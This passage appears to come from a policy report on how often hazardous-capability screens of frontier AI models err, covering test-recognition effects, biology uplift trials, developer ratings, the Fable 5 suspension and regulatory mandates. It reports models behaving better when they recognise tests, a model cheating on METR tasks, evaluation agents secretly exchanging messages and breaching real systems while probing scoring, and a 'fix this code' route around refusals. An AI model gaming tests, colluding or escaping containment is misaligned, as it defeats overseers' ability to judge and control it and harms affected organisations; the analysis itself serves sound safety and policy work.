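More trials can also make matters worse if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. deVadoss calculated this effect using the same 400 test cases and 5% failure limit as the simulation of error budgets. A system passes if it fails at most 11 cases, so a system exactly at the limit has less than a 2.5% chance of being falsely cleared.

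deVadoss assumed that the system recognises a certain share of the test cases and fails on those 60% less often than in real use. The table gives the probability of a false clearance for three true failure rates.

| Share of test cases recognised | True rate 6% | True rate 8% | True rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 25% | 1.5% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 50% | 8.7% | 0.5% | almost 0 |
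| 75% | 33% | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| All | 74% | 37% | 12% |

A system with a true failure rate of 6% should fail about 24 of the 400 cases, far more than the test allows. If it recognises every case as a test, its failure rate falls to 2.4%, and it fails only about ten. With 1,600 cases and the same standard of proof, it would pass almost every time, because the additional cases would give stronger evidence that its failure rate under test conditions is below 5%.

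The calculation uses no real language model, and the 60% is an assumption. It also treats cases as independent, so recognising one does not make the system more likely to recognise the next. Applying the result to hazard screening requires counting a successful attempt at a dangerous task as a "failure". The table then shows how large the error could be, but not how often real models cause it.

deVadoss proposes what he calls a sealed audit. The auditor secretly chooses in advance which real uses of the system to check, and examines them afterwards. Since the system cannot tell these cases from any others, the probability of a false clearance stays at 0.2% for a true failure rate of 6%. But this requires real use, which a model does not have before release. A limited release to trusted partners would provide some, although few of those partners would attempt anything dangerous.

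### Written biology tests and laboratory work

The best evidence on false alarms from tests that are too easy comes from biology, where researchers have compared written tests with laboratory results. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. An agency that relied on such questions would probably have flagged the model.

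Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices in practice. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work either with the internet alone or with the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

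The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In a survey before the trial, forecasters with strong track records and specialists predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey, which included 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

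The trial suggests that high scores on written tests overstate how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory. Participants struggled to get accurate answers on some tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. A flag based only on written tests is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it appears, at least if the mandate is concerned with novices.

But the trial does not show that such an alarm would have been false. Because only nine people completed the core tasks, it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 500 or more participants. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a mandate defined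 a hazardous model as one that doubles a novice's chance of success on such a task, these models might or might not qualify.

The results also suggested a smaller benefit. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Of those with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The participants may have got less from the models than a determined attacker would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those in the AI group never uploaded an image. But the researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, which removed obstacles that a real attacker would face. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

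A newer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect, but on tasks done at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance. The study leaves open whether AI would help as much in a laboratory, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

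Such trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in the laboratory and published six months later, by which time developers had released newer models. The 30 days of early access in the American framework would not cover even the laboratory work.

### Which error rates researchers have measured

None of these studies measured both the sensitivity and the specificity of a hazardous-capability screen on frontier models. The blind audit counted both misses and false alarms, but in detecting underperformance rather than hazardous capability, and both underperforming models in its final game were derived from one open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The statistical method's false-alarm rate covers 171 models but comes from a refusal test, not a hazardous-capability test.

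AISI has measured how much scores rise with larger budgets for frontier models up to April 2026. The results show that weaker tests miss abilities, especially in cyber, but not what share of hazardous models those tests would clear. In biology, the laboratory evidence covers only models from mid-2025 and cannot show whether flagging them as hazardous would have been correct.

The largest gap in these studies is that none tested a screen on benign models known to be just below a danger threshold, which are the most likely source of false alarms.

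## The record of frontier models screened so far

Developers and governments have had to decide about real models without knowing how often their tests are wrong. Most of these decisions rely on the developer's own results. In November 2026, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that much safety testing still took place inside companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards.

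OpenAI rates models under its Preparedness Framework, an internal rulebook whose upper levels are High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Anthropic's CB-2 level covers models that could help create novel chemical or biological weapons.

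| Model | Hazard | Result | Basis | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Biological and chemical | High | OpenAI could not rule it out | Release with added safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Cyber | High | OpenAI could not rule it out | Release with added safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Below CB-2 | Anthropic's judgement | Release to selected partners |
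| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Cyber, through a bypass of its safeguards | Export licence required | Government finding, which Anthropic disputed | Suspension, then return with a new safeguard |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Cyber | Critical | OpenAI's finding, after it first could not rule it out | Limited release, with a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests |

The four ratings by developers determined which safeguards a model needed and who could use it, but none kept a model off the market altogether.

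Mythos 5 passed because Anthropic judged that it fell short of CB-2, a high capability threshold. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A mandate with a lower threshold might have flagged the model on the same evidence.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has independent results on the safeguards of two of the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, both from November. A single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. These figures do not show which model knows more about chemical weapons.

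### Precautionary ratings

OpenAI wrote in the system card for ChatGPT agent that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it still applied the High safeguards. It also applied High safeguards for cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex because it could not rule out that the model had reached the High level.

Each of these models is either hazardous or benign by OpenAI's definition, so each rating is either a correct alarm or a false one, but nobody has established which. Critics who count precautionary ratings as false alarms and supporters who count them as dangerous models caught are both treating a lack of proof as proof of their own view.

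How precautionary ratings are counted can greatly change the estimated share of flags that are correct. Suppose a developer has flagged ten models, of which three turned out to be hazardous and one benign, while six have only precautionary ratings. Between 30% and 90% of the flags could be correct. Leaving out the six gives 75%, but that figure describes only the models that were easy enough to classify.

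A precautionary rating can also be sensible even when the model is probably benign. If a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model could help a novice make a weapon, adding safeguards may well be worth the trouble. Over many such decisions, four out of five of the models would be benign. That would be a poor record for a test meant to identify hazardous models, but it would not show that the developer had been too careful.

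Waiting to see whether a model causes harm may not show whether its rating was correct. If nobody misuses the model, it may have lacked the ability, the safeguards may have worked, or no capable attacker may have tried. Further testing is more informative. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level, and on September 1 it named Astra as its first model at that level, although this was still the developer's own verdict.

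### How much the results vary

Claude Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in three of ten runs. A checkpoint saved later in the model's development completed it in six of ten.

The success rate appears to have doubled, but ten runs of each version are too few to rule out chance. The exact 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the second. If both versions had the same true rate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided).

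The two versions may still differ in capability. If their true rates were 30% and 60%, ten runs of each would produce a statistically significant difference only about one time in eight. To detect that difference four times in five, testers would need between 40 and 50 runs of each version.

Because of this uncertainty, a screen with a fixed cut-off would reach opposite decisions. If it flagged any model that succeeded in at least half of ten runs, the first version would pass and the second would be flagged. Two screenings of an unchanged model with a true success rate of 45% would also disagree about half the time.

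METR reported a much larger spread for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and chance played little part in it. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

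If a mandate set its threshold at 40 hours, a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far below it under one scoring rule and far above it under the other, however many runs METR added. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the higher figure is better read as a sign that the test had stopped working than as an estimate of ability.

The third example comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on interactive puzzles, not hazardous capabilities. The ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day the model came out. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that feeds a model its tasks and carries out its actions. It scored 99.9% with a harness that had features, designed by OpenAI, for managing what information the model has available during a long task.

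The standard harness allows a fairer comparison between developers because every model gets the same support. For a hazard screen, however, the higher score would be more relevant if attackers could get or build similar software. The controlled studies of token budgets found the same kind of gap, but on ARC-AGI-3 changing only the harness took a frontier model from failing more than a third of the test to passing nearly all of it.

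### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The clearest case of a government blocking a frontier model began three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

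Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had already spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities.

*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a narrower way around Fable's refusals, found by researchers at Amazon. They gave Fable software with known flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues, but it wrote patches when asked to fix the code. The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that tested those patches. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for flaws.

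Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The officials decided to cut off access, it says, and President Trump approved the decision soon afterwards. According to CyberScoop, the administration reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could get round the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. CyberScoop also mentions that a second researcher claimed to have broken them.

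On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, would need a licence to use either model. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect at once. Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. S&P Global (2026) later reported that no interagency review had preceded the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the law did not require one.

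The government first relaxed the order on June 26, when it let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that this exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable became publicly available again on July 1.

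Anthropic confirmed that the technique led Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The dispute was over whether this gave attackers anything new.

Anthropic gave the same material to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried on the exploit reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic named eight of these models.

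This comparison serves the same purpose as a group of known benign models in a proper validation. If all eight models count as benign and are a fair sample, at least 69% of benign models could produce the exploit, at 95% confidence. Even if every hazardous model could also produce it, the likelihood ratio would be at most about 1.5, so producing the exploit would hardly change the odds that Fable was hazardous. Several of the eight come from the same families, so they are not fully independent, and the true limit is less certain than this calculation suggests.

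Anthropic had a stake in the result, but others reached a similar view. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, examined Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She concluded that the technique exposed ordinary defensive work and argued that any attempt to block it would make the model worse for defenders. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw the controls, arguing that other models could do the same. Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

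The government's case is harder to assess. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a statement in which Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable, but he gave no technical findings. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a political opponent, may have helped prompt the controls.

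On the published evidence, the narrow bypass that Amazon found did not justify the conclusion that Fable gave the public access to dangerous new abilities. The underlying model, Mythos 5, could still easily count as hazardous under a cyber mandate, because Anthropic itself says that it finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts.

Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses. If so, a screen that flagged any model with such a weakness would have a specificity close to zero.

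Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published a figure for what the episode cost. Anthropic listed it as a business risk in the prospectus for its stock-market listing and warned that similar actions could damage its reputation, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In *Total Recall*, the research firm Forrester said that business customers had probably suffered little, because most had not yet built the model into their products when it was suspended. A suspension six months after release could have been much more disruptive.

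The best available estimate of the financial effect comes from FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), which compared forecasts made before and after the order. The central forecast of Anthropic's market value 90 days after listing rose slightly, to $1.09 trillion, for unrelated reasons. The 10th-percentile forecast fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion after the government lifted the controls. FutureSearch attributed the remaining gap to investors' knowledge that the government could switch off the company's main product.

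Those numbers come from one forecaster's judgement, and they leave out losses to anyone except Anthropic's investors. Security teams, for example, lost a tool for almost three weeks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in late June, it complied with a government request to start with a small group of trusted partners, but said such oversight should not become the long-term default.

Some of the disruption to users continued after Fable returned. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic had already set Fable's safeguards to block many requests that were probably innocent, as a safety margin.

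### Capabilities that came to light after release

According to Anthropic's comparison, at least eight models already on the market have the same ability that Fable showed in producing that exploit. Unless Fable differed in some other relevant way, either it was a mistake to clear those models in earlier screening, or the exploit was not a good reason to withdraw Fable.

Real attacks can also reveal what a released model can do. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes a September 2025 case, also from the prospectus, in which Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 targets. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

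This case shows that skilled attackers could use a released model for harmful purposes. Whether it counts as a false clearance depends on which users the mandate names and how much the attackers could have done without the model. Anthropic concedes in the prospectus that it cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict.

There seems to be no public case in which a developer judged a frontier model to be below a named danger level and later testing proved that the released version was above it. That is mildly reassuring, but few models have been screened and mistakes can go unnoticed. Suppose an agency clears 15 unrelated models and never learns of a false clearance. Even if it would notice every one, up to 18% of such models could be hazardous, at 95% confidence. The limit rises to 36% if it would notice only half.

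Developers also have little reason to re-test older models. By the time testers have better tools and larger budgets, customers have usually moved to a newer model, and a developer gains nothing by showing that it misjudged the old one. Discovering a hazardous capability late would still matter for models with open weights, because the old copies remain in use.

### Why false alarms are hard to count

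After an agency clears a model, people's use of it eventually provides some evidence of whether the decision was right. A blocked model goes unused, so there is neither harm to confirm the agency's concern nor a harmless record to refute it. Courts have the same problem when they detain defendants before trial, since they cannot observe what a detained person would have done if released.

The example with 200 models shows how much information goes missing. On average, the agency flags 13.4 models and clears 186.6. Suppose it blocks every flagged model and eventually discovers every false clearance, of which there are 0.4. It still cannot tell how the 13.4 flagged models divide between hazardous and benign:

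| Quantity | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that are right | 0% | 100% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 97% |
| Specificity | 93% | 100% |

The agency can be fairly sure that its specificity is high because it flags few models. But it has learned nothing about how likely a given flag is to be correct, which is what the developer of a blocked model wants to know.

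A developer's protest does not show that the agency is wrong, because a company with a hazardous model may also protest if it believes the model is safe. Anthropic's objections to the Fable order became useful evidence only when the company ran the comparison with other models.

Safeguards leave a similar gap in the evidence when the agency lets a flagged model onto the market with restrictions. Fable came back, which is unusual for a blocked model, but it had a new classifier, so its record since July cannot show what would have happened if the government had left the original version alone.

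Lenders can partly solve this problem by approving a small random sample of applicants they would normally reject and seeing how many repay. An agency could not safely release flagged models at random, because someone might use one to build a weapon, so it needs indirect evidence. It could repeat the test with different tasks and testers, or give the blocked model to trusted users who report what it can do.

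It could also wait for an open-weight model to match the blocked model on the same hazard tests. If people then use that model widely without the predicted harm, the original alarm looks less convincing. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so this comparison may often become possible within a year. The comparison would be imperfect, because equal test scores do not guarantee equal abilities, and attackers may take more than a year to exploit a new ability.

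### When the test itself does damage

An agency that repeats tests to reduce its error rates also has to consider the harm the tests themselves might cause. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House settled its voluntary testing framework in August 2026, only weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. Several of those break-ins began as evaluations.

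In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, which investigated afterwards, found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

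Both kinds of accident are most likely with the models that most need testing, since a weak model that escapes its test environment can do little. Testers can reduce the risk by containing the model more tightly, but this also makes the test less realistic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, includes sandboxing during research among its main defences.

The risk grows with the number of tests. Suppose, for illustration, that each full cyber evaluation has a 1% chance of reaching a real system. Testing 24 successive versions once each would carry a 21% chance of at least one such incident, and testing each version five times would raise it to 70%. These figures assume that incidents are independent, but a single misconfigured environment could cause the same breach several times before anyone notices.

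## Error limits and re-test rules in existing mandates

No AI law in force sets a maximum error rate for hazardous-capability tests, and most don't set a score at which a developer must withhold a model. The rules differ more in whether testing is compulsory, who can stop a release and what triggers a new test.

### Duties to test in Europe, California and Australia

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols, including adversarial testing, and to document the results. It sets no pass mark. Companies may sign the Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to sort risks into tiers, decide which tiers they will accept, and release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. A bad result can therefore block release,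 but the developer sets the standard and decides whether the model meets it.

According to *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026), the European Commission can demand access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, and providers must remove technical restrictions that would obstruct an evaluation. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can order safeguards if an evaluation gives "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, a phrase nobody has translated into a probability.

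The Code has the most detailed re-test rules of any text governing AI. Developers run lighter tests during development at points they define themselves, such as a given amount of training compute. They must update their report on a released model if something has materially undermined their reasons for accepting its risks. Examples include further training, new tools and more computing power per answer. Developers must also send the Commission's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. A model that has not changed is exempt from the six-monthly update, although outsiders may have since found better ways to elicit its abilities.

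The Code also lets developers do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference on light benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The Code does not define "negligible", and a comparison with few trials can easily miss a real increase. In the earlier example of drift, 300 trials per version detected a rise from 2% to 3% only about one time in five. The Code limits this problem by requiring the reference model to have gone through the full process or been on the market before the Code appeared, which should prevent a chain of lightly tested models.

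California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk. Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not stop a developer from releasing a model that did badly in testing, provided that the developer follows its own framework and reports truthfully.

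Ziosi and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify". In their view, it mainly produces evidence for later laws. They say it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315). Outsiders could begin to estimate error rates if the published reports included the number of trials, the elicitation used and the results on positive controls, but not from a summary stating only that a model fell below the developer's threshold.

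Australia's plan would make independent evaluation compulsory. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. The announced penalties cover companies that refuse an evaluation, but the ministers have not said what would happen to a company whose model does badly in one.

Australia also has no bill that would settle the question, though the government expects to pass its AI standards early in 2027. Piper Alderman lists what the evaluation requirement will contain among the matters still open, and the closest thing to an official text is the ministers' November 10 announcement. According to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, a parliamentary committee had earlier proposed that developers who train frontier models in Australia give the Australian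 Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, early access to the models.

### The American framework and the bills that would go further

The American order of June 2026 gives agencies access to a model for up to 30 days if the developer agrees. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order contains no specifics on safety testing. Secret specifics may exist, because the National Security Agency administers classified benchmarks under the order, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains. An agency has good reason to hide its tasks from developers who might train on them, but it could publish its permitted error rates without revealing the tasks.

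The White House completed the framework by its August deadline. It covers only cyber capabilities, according to Stanciuc. The government's testing body already had voluntary agreements with developers that also cover biological and chemical weapons, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects assessments under the order to build on that work. The body has since changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

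Several bills would make testing compulsory without making a good result a condition of release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would "condition deployment on compliance" and impose daily fines. Compliance means joining the programme and handing over code, weights or training data on request, so the developer of a hazardous model could still comply fully.

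The bipartisan FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would also require independent evaluation and incident reports, according to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026). Senate negotiators have discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test products. They were also debating a role for the federal courts when the government wants to block a model, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Developers would have to show that they take reasonable precautions, but Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable.

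### Two proposals that would let someone say no

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers. It would test frontier models for cyber, biological and deception risks. According to TechCentral, developers would at first share models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Once the testing protocol had been "shown to be effective and robust", no one could deploy a model in the United States unless it had passed.

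That condition is hard to meet by waiting for hazardous models to appear. A test would have to catch 29 of them without a miss to demonstrate a sensitivity above 90%. With 15 frontier models a year, 2% of them hazardous, collecting 29 would take almost a century. If half were hazardous, it would take about four years, but the body would still need a way other than the test itself to identify them. It would probably have to build positive controls or accept a protocol as robust because experts find it convincing.

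Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects to the voluntary phase, arguing that comparable international bodies worked because breaking their rules carried real penalties. The voluntary phase also has a statistical weakness, because if developers with worrying models stay away, the body will validate its test mostly on models that are easy to clear.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June for a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with statutory power to block unsafe models. The draft bill that his company later took to Congress is narrower. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which carries Reuters' account of a Politico report, says the government could block a model only if grave harm was both foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than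 50 people dead or badly hurt, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

Under this bill, the standard of proof in court would partly substitute for a limit on error rates. If the judge required the danger to be more likely than not, a single flag from the example screen would not be enough at a base rate of 2%, because only 27% of such flags are correct. Two flags from independent tests would raise the probability that the model is hazardous to 87%. But the judge would also have to find that harm was imminent, which depends on safeguards and attackers as well as on the model's capability. Many hazardous models would therefore stay on sale.

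Under Anthropic's proposed bill, registered evaluators would periodically review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that no incident disclosed so far has come near the bill's level of harm. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

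| Rule or proposal | Is testing compulsory? | Does a bad result block release? | Is an error rate stated? | What triggers a new test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, by the developer's criteria or the Commission's order | No | A material change; six-monthly reports for the most capable models |
| US order and framework | No | No | None published | None published |
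| California's SB 53 | The developer must follow its own published plan | No | No | A new or substantially modified model needs a new report |
| Australia's plan | Yes | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| Hassabis's standards body | Later | Yes, once compulsory | No | Release of a frontier model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes | Only if a judge agrees | None reported | Periodic evaluation |

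### One developer's trigger

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a more precise trigger than any of these laws. It required a full assessment of a model that was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. Anthropic defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation also triggered an assessment. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect.

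Anthropic's rule compares each new model with the last one that was fully assessed, so a series of smaller increases in effective compute can still trigger a full assessment. If each model had three times the effective compute of the one before, a rule that compared each model only with its predecessor would never trigger a full assessment. Anthropic's rule would trigger one for the second new model, when the total increase reached nine times.

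Anthropic's 2024 policy used the same factor of four however close a model was to the danger threshold. A model far below the threshold could probably grow by more than that without becoming hazardous, while one just under it might become hazardous after a small improvement. Google DeepMind's first framework, also from 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Neither company published evidence that its number was right. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around regular risk reports.

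### China's limits on unsafe answers and needless refusals

China sets numerical limits for generative AI in GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public must assess them and register them with the authorities, who rely on the standard.

The assessor draws at least 300 questions that the service should refuse, and the service must refuse at least 95% of them. The assessor also draws at least 300 questions that the service should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. Without this second limit, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. The assessor also asks the service at least 1,000 questions from a general test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

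These limits apply to a service's answers in a sample, not to how often the assessor reaches the wrong verdict. With 300 questions, the 5% limit allows 15 needless refusals. A service that needlessly refuses exactly 5% of such questions in the long run will pass about 57% of the time, and one that refuses 8% will pass about 3% of the time. To keep the first service's chance of passing below 5%, the assessor could allow no more than eight needless refusals.

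The standard also screens content, not capability. Its list of 31 risks includes political content, discrimination and false information. A model that could design a dangerous virus would pass if it declined to discuss the subject. A capability mandate could still follow the standard in setting a separate limit for each of the two types of error. It could also include the re-test rule from the 2024 technical document that preceded the standard, under which providers are to repeat the assessment after important updates.

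### Drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a useful comparison for AI screening because it runs the best-known compulsory test before release and uses a stated error rate. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser until June, has rejected that model for AI, and TechCentral quotes him as saying "there will not be an FDA for AI".

A company must provide substantial evidence that a new drug works before selling it. The null hypothesis is that the drug has no effect, so approving a useless drug is a Type I error, like clearing a hazardous model when the rule presumes that models are hazardous. Trials conventionally use a two-sided significance level of 5%, so a useless drug will appear beneficial in 2.5% of trials and harmful in another 2.5%.

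For decades the FDA normally expected two successful trials. If the trials are independent, a useless drug passes both with a probability of 0.025², or one in 1,600. Requiring two successes also makes effective drugs fail more often. International guidelines suggest designing each trial to detect a real effect 80% to 90% of the time. At 90%, an effective drug passes both trials 81% of the time, which is the same drop in sensitivity that the confirmation rule caused in the earlier example.

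*Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents* (Downing et al., 2014) examined FDA approvals from 2005 to 2012 and found that 37% of the approved uses rested on only one main trial. In February 2026 the agency's leaders announced that one trial with confirmatory evidence would become the default. A single trial has a false-approval rate 40 times as high as two. How much the confirmatory evidence offsets this depends on its quality, which no single number captures.

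Two successes are also weaker evidence if the company can keep running trials. A company that ran six trials of a useless drug would get at least two favourable results about 0.9% of the time, 14 times as often as with exactly two trials. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) examined 74 trials of 12 approved antidepressants, of which the FDA had judged only 38 positive. A trial of an effective drug can easily fail, so this does not show that the drugs were useless. But the agency could weigh the failures only because companies had to report every trial to it, while doctors who relied on the journals saw a much more favourable record.

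A company whose drug application is rejected by the FDA may apply again. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks et al., 2014) examined 302 applications for new drugs. The FDA approved half at the first attempt and later approved 71 of the 151 it had turned down, with a median delay of 435 days. Many had to supply further evidence or resolve a specific problem, so luck on a repeat attempt does not fully explain these later approvals.

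A company needs advance approval to make a major change to an approved drug or its manufacturing process. It gives 30 days' notice of many moderate changes and lists minor ones in an annual report.

Some problems appear only after approval, because trials with a few thousand patients cannot reliably reveal harms that affect one patient in ten thousand. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third later had a significant safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a safety communication. Only three were withdrawn. Most of the other affected products were not false approvals, because a drug with a newly discovered side effect may still do more good than harm.

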